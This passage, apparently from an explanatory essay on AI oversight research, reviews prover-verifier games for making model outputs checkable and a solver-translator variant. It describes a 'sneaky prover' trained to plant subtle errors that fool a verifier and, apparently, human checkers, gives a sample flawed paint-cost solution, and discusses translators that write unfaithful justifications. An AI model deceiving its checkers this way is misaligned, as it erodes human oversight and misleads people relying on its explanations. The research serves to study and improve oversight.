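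Training a model against an answer key rather than on scores for its justifications is a little like judging forecasters on their results rather than their reasoning. The tournament suggests that a developer who has an answer key should use it, and should value justifications mainly for what other people can learn from them. The comparison is limited because every forecasting question eventually has an answer, while the question of which period to use when averaging a carer's pay may never have one, so judging the reasoning may be the only choice. A model also gets far more attempts than any forecaster to discover what its judge likes.

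### Provers and verifiers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for the trade-off in language models. They wanted solutions to be legible, meaning that a limited checker can follow them well enough to spot any errors. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to school arithmetic problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, stands in for a person with little time and scores how likely each solution is to be correct.

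Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z gives the right answer to problem x, and 0 if it doesn't. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, and let h(x) be the solution that the prover writes. Perfect training would produce two properties:

- **Completeness:** for every problem x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1. The prover is always right and always convinces the verifier.
- **Soundness:** if c(x, z) = 0, then v(x, z) = 0, for every solution z that a prover of the same kind could write. No wrong solution gets past the verifier.

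Real models can only approximate these. To learn soundness, a verifier also needs practice on wrong solutions that look right, not just on obvious mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues therefore used one model, with different instructions, in two prover roles. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. The sneaky prover tries to add a subtle flaw that changes the answer and still get the verifier to accept the solution.

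In each round of training, the verifier first learns to rank right solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds. Then the developers freeze it and train the prover against it. In the next round, a new verifier learns from examples that include the latest prover's tricks. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if provers could be any function, this game would have a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness both hold, but they have no such guarantee for real neural networks.

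The sneaky solutions became much more convincing with training. An early one that fooled the verifier answered a problem about selling lemonade with a ramble about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one answered a problem about two flatmates who split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. Paint costs $50 a gallon, and each gallon covers 400 square feet. The solution is clear and well organised, but it gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, which leads to four gallons and a cost of $100 each. The correct quotient is 2.875, so the flatmates need three gallons and owe $75 each.

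### What the prover gains by being right

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards. The table shows what each gives the helpful prover, in an invented case where the average verifier score for several solutions to the same problem is 0. (During training, the scores aren't limited to the range from 0 to 1.)

| Solution | Convincingness first | Correctness first | Verifier's score only |
|---|---|---|---|
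| Correct, score 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct, score −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, score 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, score −0.5 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |

The main results came from the first reward, which deducts a full point for a correct solution that scores below average but half a point for a wrong one that scores slightly above average. The helpful prover therefore benefits from being right only if its solution is also convincing. The developers chose this trade-off between accuracy and justification because it made the training work better.

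The second reward always ranks a correct solution above a wrong one. It worked less well, even though it sounds safer. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers soon developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any arithmetic.

The third is the closest to ordinary training on approval, since the prover receives the verifier's score whether or not its solution is right. The verifiers still became somewhat harder to fool, because each new one learned from labelled examples of earlier mistakes. But in a small pilot study, people became no better at judging the solutions.

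### The legibility tax

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover on correctness alone. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that this prover was about 80% accurate, while the one trained to be checkable was about 60% accurate. The starting model was less accurate than either. Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy lost in keeping a model checkable.

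They then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgments. People could reliably tell the starting model's right solutions from its wrong ones. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the model trained only on correctness. The decline was steepest on problems that this model couldn't solve reliably, where readers most need to be able to check the solution.

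People checking the helpful prover's solutions became faster and more accurate from one round to the next. By the end, they could judge its solutions about as well as the starting model's, although it solved many more problems. The prover's skill at convincing a small verifier therefore also helped people judge its solutions, whereas Wen and colleagues' training on approval had made people accept more wrong answers. One likely reason is that Kirchner and colleagues kept using an answer key to train their verifier to recognize convincing but wrong solutions.

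The sneaky prover's skill at deception also seems to have carried over to human checkers, who caught fewer of its errors in later rounds of the pilot study. Only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice could have affected the result. Still, a developer who uses this method produces a model trained to deceive checkers, and needs to keep it away from users.

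The size of the 20-point gap depends partly on how Kirchner and colleagues trained the models. They could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to read, and they know of no principled way to choose that point. They also didn't tune every setting. And the prover had to work out the answer and convince the verifier in the same solution. A person would probably solve fewer hard problems if they had to write each solution as a finished textbook proof, with no scratch paper.

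The method also depends on an answer key to identify wrong solutions, so it can't be applied directly to judgment calls like averaging a carer's earnings. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained to write checkable solutions to questions with known answers would also do so for questions without them, but they trained on only one set of problems and didn't test this.

### A second model to explain the first

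Kim and Lee use separate models to solve problems and explain the solutions. They train the first model, the solver, only to get the right answer, and then stop training it. The second model, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator is shown the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and writes convincing cases for wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested using a translator in their paper.

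Kirchner and colleagues defined completeness to require that the prover be right on every problem. But a model can give checkable proofs on some problems and wrong answers on others, so Kim and Lee first relax the definition to require only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions. This separates the quality of the explanation from the accuracy of the answer, much as J and C do.

They tested the idea on 1,024 school arithmetic problems:

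| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

Translation lost one right answer out of 1,024, so on this measure the tax almost disappears. The comparison with ordinary prover-verifier training is less convincing. There, the model had no room to reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. The models were also small and old by 2026 standards, with 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 as the solver and translator.

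Nobody has shown that people find these translations easier to check, and Kim and Lee ran no study with human readers. They report that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Both results are encouraging, but errors in a short, structured solution can still be hard to find.

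The reward gives some cause for concern. When the solver is wrong, the translator loses 2 points if it corrects the answer or if the verifier rates its translation less convincing than the average of four attempts. If the translation is more convincing than average, the translator still loses points, but with four attempts it loses at most about 1.7. The translator therefore always does better by making a wrong answer look slightly more convincing than average than by making the error obvious. The verifier is also being trained to reject wrong answers, which may limit the damage, but only tests with people could show how much.

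The accuracy figures also count every right answer, whether or not the verifier accepts its translation. A service that showed users only the answers that passed would still withhold right answers that the translator failed to make checkable. Some of the lost accuracy might then reappear as lower coverage.

### Whose reasons the translation gives

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver's text, and 99.8% of the translations did. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness to the solver's reasons.

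Suppose the solver adds up the areas of the flatmates' rooms wrongly and gets 1,050 square feet instead of 1,150. Dividing by 400 gives 2.625, which still rounds up to three gallons, so each flatmate's share is still $75. The translator can write out the correct sum and reach the same answer. Its solution is valid and would count as faithful under Kim and Lee's definition, but the reader doesn't learn that the solver can't be trusted to add.

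An explanation that doesn't give the real reason for an answer hardly matters for a single arithmetic problem. It matters more when one model refuses someone a benefit and a second model writes the refusal letter, because the person could end up disputing a reason that had no effect on the decision.

An evaluator could measure this by planting harmless mistakes in the solver's text and counting how often the translator repeats them, mentions them or silently corrects them. If the translator usually corrects them silently, it is writing its own justification.

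Not training the solver to satisfy a verifier also helps with faithfulness. A translator gives users a readable explanation, while an auditor can still read the solver's own reasoning.

### Finding the source of the cost

A legibility tax can come from the task, the checker or the training method, and each needs a different remedy. Suppose a model trained on correctness answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a model trained to be checkable answers only 60 of those 80 correctly. To find out why the second model missed the other 20, an evaluator can ask an expert with plenty of time to write the best justification she can for each, using everything in R, the set of admissible reasons.

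If the expert can't meet the standard of support, the loss of accuracy comes from the task itself. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily without being able to say how. The jam study may be another, if the students knew what they liked but didn't have the vocabulary to explain it. No training method would help in these cases, or with the assistant limited to the 2020 guidance on carers' earnings. The evaluator has to enlarge R, lower the standard or accept the lower accuracy.

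Sometimes a checker rejects an expert's good justification because the checker is too limited. It may need more time, better tools or more knowledge. Kirchner and colleagues saw signs of this when they varied the size of the verifier. When the verifier had used one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power in training, the process was unstable and produced weak provers whose answers were hard to read. Verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size worked well. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool in later rounds, and its provers gave accurate answers that were hard to read, possibly because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poor settings caused the failures with the smallest and largest verifiers.

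Simonson's students didn't know their checker's tastes, so they looked for reasons that anyone would accept. Telling them what the class preferred might have removed that problem, but it could have led them to copy the class, as Tetlock warns. For a model judge, it seems better to publish the criteria for good support without including the judge's opinion of the answer.

If the checker accepts the expert's justification, the model could have kept its answer, and the loss of accuracy comes from the training method. Much of the loss that Kirchner and colleagues measured is probably of this kind. School arithmetic problems have short solutions that people can follow, so the task didn't force the prover to give up any right answers. But their preferred reward penalized right answers that were unconvincing. The helpful prover also shared its network with a sneaky prover that was learning to be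 wrong, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round. Kim and Lee's result fits this explanation, since their solver kept its accuracy when a separate model wrote the explanations. A judge that marks models down for hedging could cause a similar loss.

Without an answer key, nobody can measure whether aiming for justification reduces accuracy. A developer who plans to train on questions that lack one could mix in some questions with known answers, keep those answers out of the reward, and check whether accuracy on those questions falls as justification scores rise.
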